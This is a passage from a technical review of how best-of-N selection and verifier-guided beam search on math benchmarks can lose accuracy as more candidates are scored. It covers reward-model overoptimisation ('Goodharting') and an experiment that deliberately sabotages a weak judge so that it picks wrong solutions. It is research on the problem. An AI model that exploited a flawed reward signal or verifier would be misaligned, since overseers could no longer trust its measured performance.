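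γ can be high even if accuracy has not fallen. Kim and colleagues fitted curves of the form x(α − βx), where x is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At N = 1,024, x is 2.44. Suppose the reward model's score follows x and accuracy follows x(1 − 0.2x), on the same scale. Accuracy then rises throughout the tested range and would peak at about N = 1,400, but γ is 0.48 at N = 1,024. If accuracy follows x(1 − 0.3x) instead, it peaks at N = 43 and γ is 0.95. The benchmark scores therefore predict how far a reward model's score exceeds accuracy, which is related to a downturn but can occur without one.

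Kim and colleagues also tested 390 problems translated from Chinese college entrance exams. They sampled 64 solutions per problem and reported no other N, so we can't tell whether accuracy had peaked. Models with a low γ on MATH-500 tended to do well on the exam problems too.

### MATH results up to 32 samples

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a broader benchmark from five subjects. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of four generators, the open models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B and the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. For each reward model, they plotted accuracy from N = 1 to 32 and recorded the highest accuracy on the curve and the accuracy at N = 32. The downturn is the difference between these two values.

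Their example of overoptimisation is MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems on which many reward models lost accuracy as N grew. They do not report a comparable decline on MATH, and Gui and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in 2026, found failures among the top scores only in programming.

The reward models' accuracy in simple comparisons was also higher on MATH. Frick and colleagues gave each model pairs of one right and one wrong solution from the same generator, so that guessing would succeed half the time:

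| Reward model | MATH | MBPP Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 71% | 54% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 52% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 59% |
| Always prefer the longer solution | 50% | 31% |

Preferring the longer solution did no better than guessing on MATH and much worse than guessing on programming, so a reward model that favors longer solutions would lose more accuracy on programming. Nemotron has almost 50 times as many parameters as InternLM2-7B but did worse on MATH, which is another reason to doubt that size alone makes a reward model reliable.

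Frick and colleagues' choice of problems affects their curves. They generally dropped problems that a generator solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Removing the easiest problems could hide a decline, but removing the hardest makes one easier to see. Even at a 10% success rate, a pool of 32 samples contains a right solution 97% of the time. Coverage on the remaining problems was therefore almost complete by N = 32, and a reward model with many decoys should have started to lose accuracy by then. Rarer decoys could still lower accuracy at a few hundred samples, the range where the OpenAssistant models lost accuracy.

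### Accidental and deliberate errors

Experiments on MATH problems have tested scorers designed to mislead and scorers that, like the reward models above, mislead unintentionally. For the second kind, researchers trained small language models to distinguish reasoning that leads to right answers from reasoning that leads to wrong ones. Accuracy often rose with N and then fell. Because these scorers were trained on correctness, the result is further evidence about weak outcome verifiers, not about preference training.

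In the deliberate case, the experimenter subtracts a little of a stronger judge's score from the weak one:

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score.

Suppose the weak judge scores a right solution at 0.90 and a wrong one at 0.89, while the strong judge scores them at 0.95 and 0.10. With ε = 0.05, the combined scores are 0.81 and 0.84, so best-of-N returns the wrong solution, which the weak judge scores only 0.01 lower than the right one. In the experiments, this sabotage lowered accuracy substantially before the weak judge's scores dropped noticeably. The method needs a strong judge that already scores right solutions above wrong ones, so the size of the accuracy loss doesn't measure how often an ordinary reward model errs.

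### Does preference training explain the earlier peak?

The OpenAssistant reward model peaked at 256 samples or fewer, and the 2021 math verifier peaked at 400. But Shao and colleagues' smaller math verifiers also declined within 256 samples, and Hosseini and colleagues' math outcome verifier gave no useful improvement after 4. These results overlap too much to say that general-purpose reward models usually peak earlier than math verifiers.

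Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is also a much stronger generator than the 2021 one, which solved about a fifth of GSM8K with a single guess. With a stronger generator, extra samples stop helping sooner, so accuracy can peak at a smaller N even with the same verifier. In the decoy model, with one decoy per thousand samples, raising the share of correct solutions from 20% to 70% moves the peak from N = 24 to N = 6. The generator alone could explain the difference between a peak at 400 and one at 256 or below.

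It may also matter whether a reward model was trained on solutions from the generator it ranks. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier this way, an advantage that a public reward model lacks. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that math outcome verifiers trained on one model's solutions did worse on solutions from other generators.

The OpenAssistant model and the 2021 verifier also differ in prompt format, which could explain part of the gap between them. Frick and colleagues also had ordinary chat models judge the pairs of MATH solutions, using two sets of instructions. Claude 3.5 chose the right solution 86% of the time with one set and 63% with the other. Changes to the input can affect trained scorers too. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question did little harm to best-of-N accuracy, while substituting a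 shuffled question did the most harm. For one reward model on MATH-500, Gui and colleagues moved the peak from N = 64 to N = 4 by changing only the input format, though the fall after N = 64 was too small to distinguish from chance.

The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because both kinds of scorer ranked the same solutions and were graded the same way. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, a step-level verifier trained for mathematics, was the most accurate of the 14 scorers at N = 64. This is evidence that training on mathematics improves selection, but the verifier also started from a strong recent base model, which had made a clear difference in the Qwen team's tests. None of these experiments trains the same base model once on preferences and once on correctness, then compares the two curves on the same solutions.

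## Is the decline seen in step-by-step search the same effect?

Best-of-N uses the verifier only after the generator has finished every solution. Step-by-step search uses the verifier's scores for partial solutions to guide the generator as it writes. Several papers report that this search gets worse, or loses its advantage, as it considers more candidates. Mistakes that the verifier scores highly cause some of these failures, as they do in best-of-N, but search can also fail in ways that best-of-N can't. In some of the reported failures, accuracy or coverage kept rising, only more slowly than with plain sampling, so these were not declines.

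### How beam search works

The usual method is step-level beam search. Snell, Lee and colleagues describe their version in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*:

1. The generator writes N candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best N/M.
3. The generator writes M different next steps for each one kept, which makes N candidates again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the solutions are complete, or for at most 40 rounds.

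With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four partial solutions at each step and continues each in four ways. It ends with 16 complete solutions, and the verifier's scores determine which of their answers is chosen.

Step-by-step search can greatly reduce the sampling needed. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Only about one in 1,000 complete solutions would be correct, but a verifier that recognised correct steps could find a correct solution with a few candidates per step.

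Search can lose a correct solution because it discards partial solutions for good. In the earlier problem, Andy walks 50 metres to school, then back home and on to the market, 140 metres in all. Suppose the generator writes four first steps and the search keeps the two with the highest scores (the scores here are invented). Two steps leave out the walk home and subtract 50 from 140, and they score 0.80 and 0.75. The correct step calculates that school and back is 100 metres and scores 0.70. The last adds 50 to 140 and scores 0.15. The search drops the correct step, so all four finished solutions will probably answer 90. Best-of-4 would have finished the correct solution too. Its last step, 140 − 100 = 40, might score 0.95, and the last-step rule would then select it despite its low first score.

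In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for searches that rank candidates by the generator's own probabilities. They construct a case in which a search that keeps one candidate loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

The risk also grows with each step. A ten-step solution goes through nine cuts before the final choice. If each cut has a 2% chance of removing every correct path, the overall chance of losing them all is 17%.

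Repeated cuts also select for high scores much more strongly than best-of-N does at the same N. If the scores of successive steps were independent, a random ten-step solution would pass nine cuts to the top quarter about once in 260,000 tries. Real scores are correlated, so the true figure is less extreme, but a search with N = 256 can still reach scores that best-of-256 would almost never reach. A fault at the very top of the verifier's range could therefore lower the accuracy of search at a much smaller N than it would for best-of-N.

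### Beam search against best-of-N on MATH

Snell and colleagues used a version of PaLM 2 as the generator and tested budgets of up to 256 on the 500 MATH test problems. They first trained their step-level verifier on the human labels in PRM800K, but found it easy to exploit even with best-of-N, probably because the labelled solutions came from GPT-4 and differed from PaLM 2's. They then used Monte Carlo labels instead.

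At small budgets, beam search beat best-of-N. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at high budgets best-of-N overtook it. This reversal can happen without accuracy falling for either method.

The results by difficulty do include a fall. Snell and colleagues split the problems into fifths by difficulty, as Lightman and colleagues had, and compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256:

- On the two easiest fifths, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, while best-of-N showed no such loss.
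- On the next two fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-N.
- On the hardest fifth, neither method made much progress.

This decline resembles the slight one that Lightman and colleagues' outcome verifier showed on easy problems, but here the verifier scored individual steps and the decline appeared only under search. Snell and colleagues attribute it to exploitation of the verifier. Some searches produced repetitive steps that added almost no information, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. These examples support the explanation better than the curve alone does, because they show what the verifier overrated.

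The size of the fall is uncertain because the text gives no accuracies for it and each fifth has only about 100 problems. If ten of those problems went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by six points, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Two other sizes of PaLM 2 showed broadly similar patterns, so chance is a less likely explanation.

The final selection rule also matters. Both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, as Uesato and colleagues had on GSM8K. This protects beam search from verifier errors less than it protects best-of-N, because many of beam search's final solutions share their early steps, and a single overrated first step can appear in every solution counted.

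Snell and colleagues also tried to make the early scores more reliable with lookahead search, which continues each candidate for up to three more steps before scoring it. With the same amount of compute, lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods.

An appendix to the same paper contains a more direct parallel to the 2021 result, without search. Using plain best-of-N with an outcome verifier, the authors observed "Goodharting at higher budgets" in a plot with budgets up to about 2,000. They do not report this for the step-level verifier built from the same base model, or for the outcome verifier when they used it to weight votes rather than to pick the top solution. The text does not give the peak or the size of the fall.

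### Search that improves more slowly than sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) reports much larger gaps, but it measures coverage, which doesn't require a verifier to choose the final answer. It compares beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently.

They used two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two kinds of verifier. One was an outcome value model, which predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. The other was a step-level verifier trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels. The search generated eight continuations for each partial solution it kept, so a search that returned 32 solutions generated 256 candidates at every step.

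With one solution, search was well ahead on both GSM8K and MATH. With 32, it trailed repeated sampling everywhere:

| Verifier guiding the search | Gap on GSM8K at 32 | Gap on MATH at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | About 10 points | About 20 points |
| Step-level verifier | About 5 points | Nearly 30 points |

The same researchers' follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), gives exact coverage for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, with an outcome value model guiding the search:

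| Complete solutions | Search | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| 8 | 84.0% | 84.7% |
| 16 | 85.8% | 90.8% |

Search gained more than ten points between 1 and 16 solutions, so these figures show no peak. It fell behind because repeated sampling gained almost 38 points.

The last row also doesn't show that repeated sampling would give better answers. With one solution, coverage and accuracy are the same, so the search answered 75.4% of the problems correctly. The 90.8% is only an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that picks among the 16 solutions. In Yu, Gao and Wang's 2023 experiment, which used the same base model and a similar verifier, best-of-20 reached 81.8%.

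Measuring coverage also explains why the results by difficulty seem to contradict those of Snell and colleagues. For DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, the lead of search over repeated sampling, in percentage points, was:

| Verifier and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
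| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step-level verifier, 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step-level verifier, 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

At 32 solutions, search did worst on the harder problems, whereas in the PaLM 2 experiment it lost accuracy on the easy ones. Coverage requires only one right solution per problem. On an easy problem most paths lead to the right answer, so a search can keep many bad paths and still return a right solution. On a hard problem few paths are right, and a search can easily discard them. Coverage also counts a problem as solved when repeated sampling produces one right solution in 32, even though a real selector might well miss it.

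The follow-up reduced the gap by estimating how uncertain each score was and choosing more randomly where uncertainty was higher. Coverage with 16 solutions rose from 85.8% to 90.5%, almost the same as repeated sampling, but coverage with one solution dropped from 75.4% to 67.8%. Adding randomness makes a search behave more like plain sampling, so some of the gain would have come even if the uncertainty estimates were poor.

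### More candidates for the same number of places

Yu, Li and Wang ran two other tests that come closer to a selection curve. In the first, they increased the number of candidates at each step while the search always returned eight solutions. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell. Repeated sampling can't explain this, because every search returned the same number of solutions.

The second test covered only the verifier's first selection. The generator wrote up to 256 first steps, and the verifier kept a fixed number of them, up to 16. A first step counted as valid if any attempt to complete the solution from it succeeded, as in Math-Shepherd's labelling (16 attempts on MATH). Yu, Li and Wang measured the share of problems for which the verifier kept at least one valid step. As the number of candidates grew, that share rose slightly, levelled off or fell, depending on the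 setting.

If the search kept only one candidate step, it would be best-of-N applied to first steps instead of whole solutions, and a fall in accuracy would point to the same fault in the verifier's top scores. This test is therefore the part of the paper most relevant to peaks in best-of-N curves, though the text gives no numbers for the cases where accuracy falls.

The paper also compares the verifier with an ideal selector, which succeeds whenever any of the candidates is valid. The gap between the two probably overstates the verifier's errors. With 256 first steps and 16 attempts from each, the ideal selector has 4,096 chances to find a right solution, while the eight steps the verifier chooses have only 128. Suppose every first step were equally good and each attempt succeeded one time in 1,000. The ideal selector would succeed on 98% of problems and any choice of eight steps on only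 12%, even though the verifier had made no mistakes. A fall in the verifier's own curve doesn't have this problem, because the number of attempts from the chosen steps stays the same.

### Failures particular to search

Partial solutions are harder to judge than finished ones. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 sets of maths problems. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect verifier would show some drop, since the generator can still go wrong after a good start. But search has to act on those early scores. Beam search's best average accuracy was 71.9%, against 72.7% for best-of-8. The difference was not significant, but beam search generated considerably more text.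 When the search kept only the top-scoring step each time, raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%.

Search can also lose variety. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* describes searches in which one step scored so high that every surviving solution descended from it. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator on MATH-500, beam search did better overall than best-of-N and matched best-of-256 with only 16 candidates. On the easier problems, though, it tended to do worse than best-of-N and even majority voting, especially at large budgets. Splitting the search into independent subtrees, so that candidates in one can't displace those in another, improved results at large N.

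A poorly matched verifier makes this worse because it guides the generation of solutions as well as the final choice. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested budgets from 4 to 256 and found that search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow verifiers could do worse than majority voting. With Skywork's and Qwen's verifiers, the same Llama generator improved substantially as the budget grew. One RLHFlow verifier led the search to wrong answers by favouring short solutions, much like the one- and two-step solutions in the PaLM 2 experiment.

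Other searches have scaled well. *Value-Guided Search* (2025) used a verifier trained on 2.5 million reasoning traces to guide a search that improved faster than best-of-N or majority voting on recent competition problems. *LEDOM* (2025) used a language model that reads text in reverse to help score the steps, and reports that accuracy rose steadily from N = 1 to 64 on GSM8K and MATH-500.

### A predicted peak that nobody has found

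Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, treat best-of-N as a beam search with a single step and derive one limit for both. If right candidates are better than wrong ones by Δ, and the scores contain bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ, the largest useful number of candidates is

1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²).

For Δ/σ = 2.33 this gives about 16. But the model assumes that exactly one candidate is right no matter how many there are, so every added candidate is wrong and must lower accuracy. When the generator samples at random, some of the extra candidates are right, and Gui and colleagues showed that independent bell-curve noise then never lowers best-of-N accuracy. Dalal and colleagues call their assumption a worst case, and their formula a lower limit on how far search can safely go.

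Their experiment covered ten subjects, including mathematics, and kept one to four partial solutions, with at most 16 candidates per step. With Math-Shepherd's verifier, all three generators did best at the largest setting. Accuracy fell only when the score was the generator's own confidence in its text, which involves no trained verifier, and then for two of the three generators. So, despite its title, the paper is not evidence that accuracy peaks with step-level verifiers.

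### Which results show a decline?

| Result | What happened as candidates increased | Citable as peak-then-decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues: plain best-of-N, outcome verifier | Overoptimisation reported at high budgets | Yes, for best-of-N, but without a figure for the peak |
| Snell and colleagues: beam search, easy problems | Accuracy fell | As a decline in search only |
| Snell and colleagues: beam search, all problems | Best-of-N overtook search | No |
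| Yu, Li and Wang: more complete solutions | Coverage grew more slowly than with repeated sampling | No |
| Yu, Li and Wang: more candidates, eight solutions returned | Coverage stalled or fell | As a decline in coverage, in some settings |
| Yu, Li and Wang: first cut, up to 256 candidates | Success rose slightly, levelled off or fell | As a decline in choosing first steps, in some settings |
| Dalal and colleagues: search with a step-level verifier | Accuracy was highest at the largest setting | No |

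The gaps of 10 to 30 points in *Scaling Flaws* are differences in coverage between two methods, but they are the easiest figures to misquote as lost accuracy. Even where beam search does lose accuracy, the N at which the decline starts is weak evidence of where best-of-N would peak with the same verifier.

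## Did more training data or a larger verifier move the peak?

A verifier may give some wrong solutions high scores because it trained on too few examples or has too few parameters to learn from them. More data or a larger verifier might then move the peak to a larger N. Many papers report that one or the other raised accuracy, but most measured accuracy at only one or two values of N, which gives little information about where the curve peaks. In the decoy model, making decoys ten times rarer greatly raised accuracy at N = 100 but moved the peak only slightly.

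### Accuracy at a fixed N

Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of GSM8K training problems and compared best-of-100 with a single guess from a fine-tuned model. With few training problems, the verifier didn't help. They believe it overfitted to the final answers before it could learn what correct reasoning looks like. With enough problems, best-of-100 was much more accurate than the single guess, and the 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems to produce this gain than the 6-billion-parameter one.

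An early peak could have produced the same result. If accuracy with a verifier trained on few problems peaked at N = 10, best-of-100 might be no better than a single guess even though best-of-10 was better. A test at N = 100 alone can't distinguish that verifier from one that ranks solutions badly at every N. Fewer training problems also meant a weaker generator, because both models learned from the same set.

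Cobbe and colleagues then varied the sizes of the two models separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so extra parameters helped more in the generator than in the verifier.

They also found two ways to reduce overfitting. One was their usual method of training the verifier to estimate correctness after every token, instead of only at the end of the solution. The end-of-solution verifier improved faster at first but soon overfitted, while the token-level verifier was still improving late in training. The other was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. With 20% dropout, the end-of-solution verifier became about as accurate as the token-level one, which dropout helped only slightly. Overfitting is a plausible cause of wrong solutions getting high scores, but the only selection curve in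 the paper comes from verifiers with the standard training, so it doesn't show whether reducing overfitting further would move the peak.

Lightman and colleagues varied the number of training solutions per MATH problem from 1 to 200 in their small-scale experiment and measured accuracy at N = 500. The verifier trained on step labels gave the highest accuracy at every training-set size.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* also tested whether choosing training solutions well could make up for having fewer of them. A small verifier, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for training, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and the rest were the highest-scoring of the remainder. Comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the results with and without this active learning gave an estimated 2.6-fold gain in data efficiency. The verifier trained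 on 200 selected solutions per problem fell slightly below the trend, probably because taking 200 out of 1,000 leaves little room to be selective. Retraining the small verifier between rounds of selection was unstable and brought no improvement.

Active learning targets wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, so it could well move the peak. However, Lightman and colleagues plotted accuracy against N only for verifiers trained on 200 solutions per problem, so their experiment doesn't show whether the curve changed shape as the training set grew.

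The effect of extra data also depends on whether it adds new problems or more solutions to the same ones. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on up to 11,000 maths problems with up to 40 solutions each. For the same number of training examples, using more problems with fewer solutions to each gave higher accuracy on MATH-500. The advantage was larger at N = 64 than at N = 4, so the verifiers trained on more problems gained more from the extra samples, but two values of N are too few to locate a peak.

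More training data may not help small verifiers on hard problems. *AceMath* trained reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tracked their accuracy during training. All of them improved steadily on GSM8K. On harder benchmarks such as OlympiadBench, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved, while those with 14 and 32 billion did better.

### A formula for the whole curve

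The best-known attempt to predict the peak comes from outside mathematics. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied general instructions written for a chatbot. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Finally, they used the smaller models for best-of-N and recorded the true reward of the selected answers.

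They measured the amount of selection by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

The average gain in true reward over a single sample closely followed

gain = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The gain is highest at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

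Under the formula, if better training raises both a and b by 20%, the accuracy gain is 20% larger at every N, but the peak stays where it was. If b falls and a doesn't, the peak moves to a larger N.

Gao and colleagues attribute b mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which a high score no longer indicates quality. As reward models got larger, b fell smoothly and the peak true reward, a²/4b, rose. Together, these trends mean that larger reward models peaked at larger N, because the N at the peak increases with a/b. If a rises or stays the same while b falls, a/b rises. If a falls, a²/4b can rise only if b falls by a larger proportion than a, so a/b still rises.

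More training data also raised true reward and reduced the decline. But a and b changed less regularly with data than with size, and the paper gives no rule for how far a given amount of data moves the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693 (lower is better). Longer training on the same data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

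Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, whereas Cobbe and colleagues' larger verifier needed fewer problems. Gao and colleagues note that this finding conflicts with some of their other internal results, so it may be a quirk of the setup.

They also tried generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from best-of-N, but its reward peaked at almost the same d. This may not hold for mathematics, since a stronger generator made the peak come earlier in the decoy model.

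The smooth formula describes an average over many prompts, and individual prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" at N = 10, an answer about a tornado from N = 100 to N = 1,000, and one about a pothole at N = 30,000. The large reward model scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge answer, so its "true" reward is only an approximation.

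### What the formula would mean for GSM8K

Suppose that accuracy on GSM8K followed the same formula and peaked at N = 400, as in the 2021 experiment. This is only an illustration, because Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to a reward score on a different task. At N = 400, d is 2.235, so a/b is twice that, or 4.47. As a share of the gain at the peak, the gain at any other N is then

1 − (d/2.235 − 1)².

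The table compares this with a decoy model that also peaks near N = 400, in which one solution in 100 is right and one in 5,500 is a decoy:

| N | d | Share of peak gain, formula | Share of peak gain, decoy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.184 | 78% | 9% |
| 100 | 1.901 | 98% | 68% |
| 400 | 2.235 | 100% | 100% |
| 3,200 | 2.659 | 96% | 61% |
| 60,000 | 3.163 | 83% | −1% |

We can't work out how far accuracy fell after N = 400 just from knowing that it peaked there. Under the formula, the gain at N = 3,200 is only about 4% smaller than at the peak, while in the decoy model it is almost 40% smaller. If best-of-N raised accuracy from 20% to 40% at the peak, the formula would give 39.3% at N = 3,200. That loss of nine or ten of the 1,319 test problems would be hard to distinguish from chance.

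The formula's curve is so flat near the top that a small change in the verifier can move the peak a long way. Raising a/b by 10% moves it from N = 400 to about N = 1,140, and lowering a/b by 10% moves it to about 150. The flatness also makes it easy for an experimenter to misjudge the peak by that much.

Kim and colleagues fitted the same formula to accuracy on MATH-500, but their 14 public models differ in many ways, so the fits can't isolate the effect of training data or size.

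### Maths curves for different amounts of training data

One maths experiment, in Kim and colleagues' 2024 work on RewardMATH, plots whole curves for reward models trained on different amounts of data. It uses a synthetic setup like the one above, in which one reward model provides the "true" reward for others. Models trained on less data reached their highest true reward at a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-N means fewer samples. Kim and colleagues conclude that larger datasets can help reduce overoptimisation.

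This is the most direct evidence that more data moves the peak, but it shows only the direction of the effect, because the published summary gives neither the sizes of the training sets nor the values of N at the peaks. The conclusion covers both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, and the peak it describes is in the true-reward score. Kim and colleagues add that too much optimisation can also lower accuracy, but they don't say that the accuracy peak moved with the amount of data.

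Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran a much larger experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard, and tested them up to N = 8,192. Only 14 of the 128 test prompts were about mathematics.

They found that the highest true reward grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M increases from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and one using ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two.

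These fits describe the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues plot full curves for four training-set sizes but give no formula for the N at which each curve peaked. They define the peak as the highest reward among the tested values of N, so a curve still rising at N = 8,192 would count as peaking there.

Their theory does suggest how N should grow with the data. It treats the rewards of all possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and only a share p of those will be relevant to a given prompt, so the data can't support a much larger gain than picking the best of about 2pM answers. Beyond a Kullback–Leibler divergence of roughly ln(2pM), further selection brings no additional gain.

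For large N, the divergence is close to ln N − 1, so this limit on useful N grows in proportion to M. Ten times the data would justify up to ten times as many samples. Aouad and colleagues' method for approaching the limit is less efficient because it compares every pair in a fixed set of answers. Its useful N grows in proportion to √M, so ten times the data would justify only about three times as many samples.

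Under both results, a reward model's gain stops growing but could then stay level, so neither result implies a peak. The assumption that answers are independent also fits mathematics poorly, because a verifier that has learned to check subtraction can use that skill on solutions it has never seen.

### Maths curves for different verifier sizes

Hou and colleagues come closest to testing verifier size on mathematics. They plotted best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 for outcome and step-level verifiers of several sizes, built on language models with 9 billion parameters or more. GLM4-9B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the solutions. Larger verifiers were more accurate, and more samples generally helped. The only declines they mention are on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

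Hou and colleagues reported no peak on mathematics, so their results don't show whether a larger verifier would move one. The largest N they mention is 64, well below the 400 samples at which accuracy peaked in 2021. Their smallest verifier was also larger than the 7-billion-parameter verifiers for which Shao and colleagues had reported a decline within 256 samples.

Accuracy with Shao and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models kept rising over the same range, but they enlarged the generator and the verifier together, so either could explain the difference. Cobbe and colleagues plotted accuracy against N only for their 6-billion-parameter models, so they didn't settle whether verifier size matters either. No maths experiment has yet held the generator and training data fixed, changed only the verifier's size, and reported how far the peak moved.

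Such an experiment would also need several training runs at each size, because with only one, a later peak for the larger verifier could be an accident of that run. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares several 44-million-parameter reward models on a task outside mathematics. The one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, but most of their data points were averages over several runs, which can hide differences between runs. A conference presentation titled *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also reports that reward models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how they overoptimise.

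## Which reported declines held up when others tested them?

A decline that appears with one trained verifier may be an accident of its training run, so it counts for more if other researchers see it too. If they repeated the experiment with the same models and data, a different result would cast doubt on the original. Testing the same claim with other models shows how general the decline is, and the original may still be real even if accuracy doesn't fall in those tests.

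The size of the decline can depend heavily on the generator, as Gui and colleagues found on the programming problems in MBPP Plus. When the reward model Eurus-RM-7B chose among candidate programs, accuracy fell from its peak to N = 32 by 1.1 percentage points with programs by Llama 3 8B and by 17.8 points with programs by Claude 3 Haiku. A test that finds no decline with a new generator is therefore not a failed replication.

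### Has anyone repeated the 2021 experiment?

No exact repeat of the GSM8K experiment appears to have been published, and outsiders probably couldn't do one. They would need the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifiers, or at least the sampled solutions with their scores. OpenAI released the problems and example solutions to each test problem from both model sizes, with and without a verifier. These are not enough to redraw the curve, which needs hundreds of scored solutions per problem. Neither the release notes nor the paper mentions the models' weights.

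Cobbe and colleagues published their main settings, though, including a learning rate of 10^−5 for the verifier and a limit of 400 tokens per solution, so anyone could follow their method with an open model. A replication may not need to match every detail, because raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made a negligible difference, as did training the verifier with another common loss function. But they normally tested at N = 100, so these choices might still matter beyond the peak in accuracy.

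Yu, Gao and Wang followed the 2021 recipe most closely, using LLaMA2-7B, but sampled at most N = 100 solutions per problem. *TinyGSM* (2023) also used a separate verifier, to raise the accuracy of generators with up to 1.3 billion parameters that had stalled below 70% on GSM8K. It was not meant to test the peak reported in 2021.

### How large does a drop have to be?

Suppose a verifier reaches 72% on 500 problems. The standard error of that figure is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 500), or 2 percentage points, which seems to make a drop of one point meaningless. But both ends of a selection curve use the same problems, so only those whose result changes matter. If b problems go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, out of n, the drop is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

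√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If 15 problems go from right to wrong (b) and 10 go from wrong to right (c), accuracy drops by 1 point, with a standard error of about 1 point. This is weak evidence of a decline, because if each of the 25 changes were equally likely to go either way, at least 15 would go from right to wrong 21% of the time. A split of 18 to 7, a drop of 2.2 points, would be more convincing, because 18 or more would go from right to wrong by chance only about 2% of the time.

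The threshold depends heavily on the size of the test set. If 5% of the problems change, a drop must reach about 4 points on 128 problems to be twice its standard error. On 500 problems it must reach 2 points, and on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems 1.2 points. (When a curve averages over many draws from a pool, each problem's result is a fraction instead of simply right or wrong. The standard error then comes from the spread of the changes across problems.)

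#### Error bars that shrink by construction

Many published error bars show only the spread between random subsets of one pool of solutions, which overlap more and more as N grows.

If a pool contains 10,000 solutions to one problem, its top-ranked solution appears in 1% of the subsets at N = 100 and in half of them at N = 5,000. That solution is selected whenever it appears, and at N = 5,000 one of the top five is selected about 97% of the time. At N = 10,000 every subset is the whole pool, so the result never changes and the error bar has zero length. A second pool might well have a different top solution, but the error bar doesn't reflect that, or the uncertainty from testing a limited number of problems.

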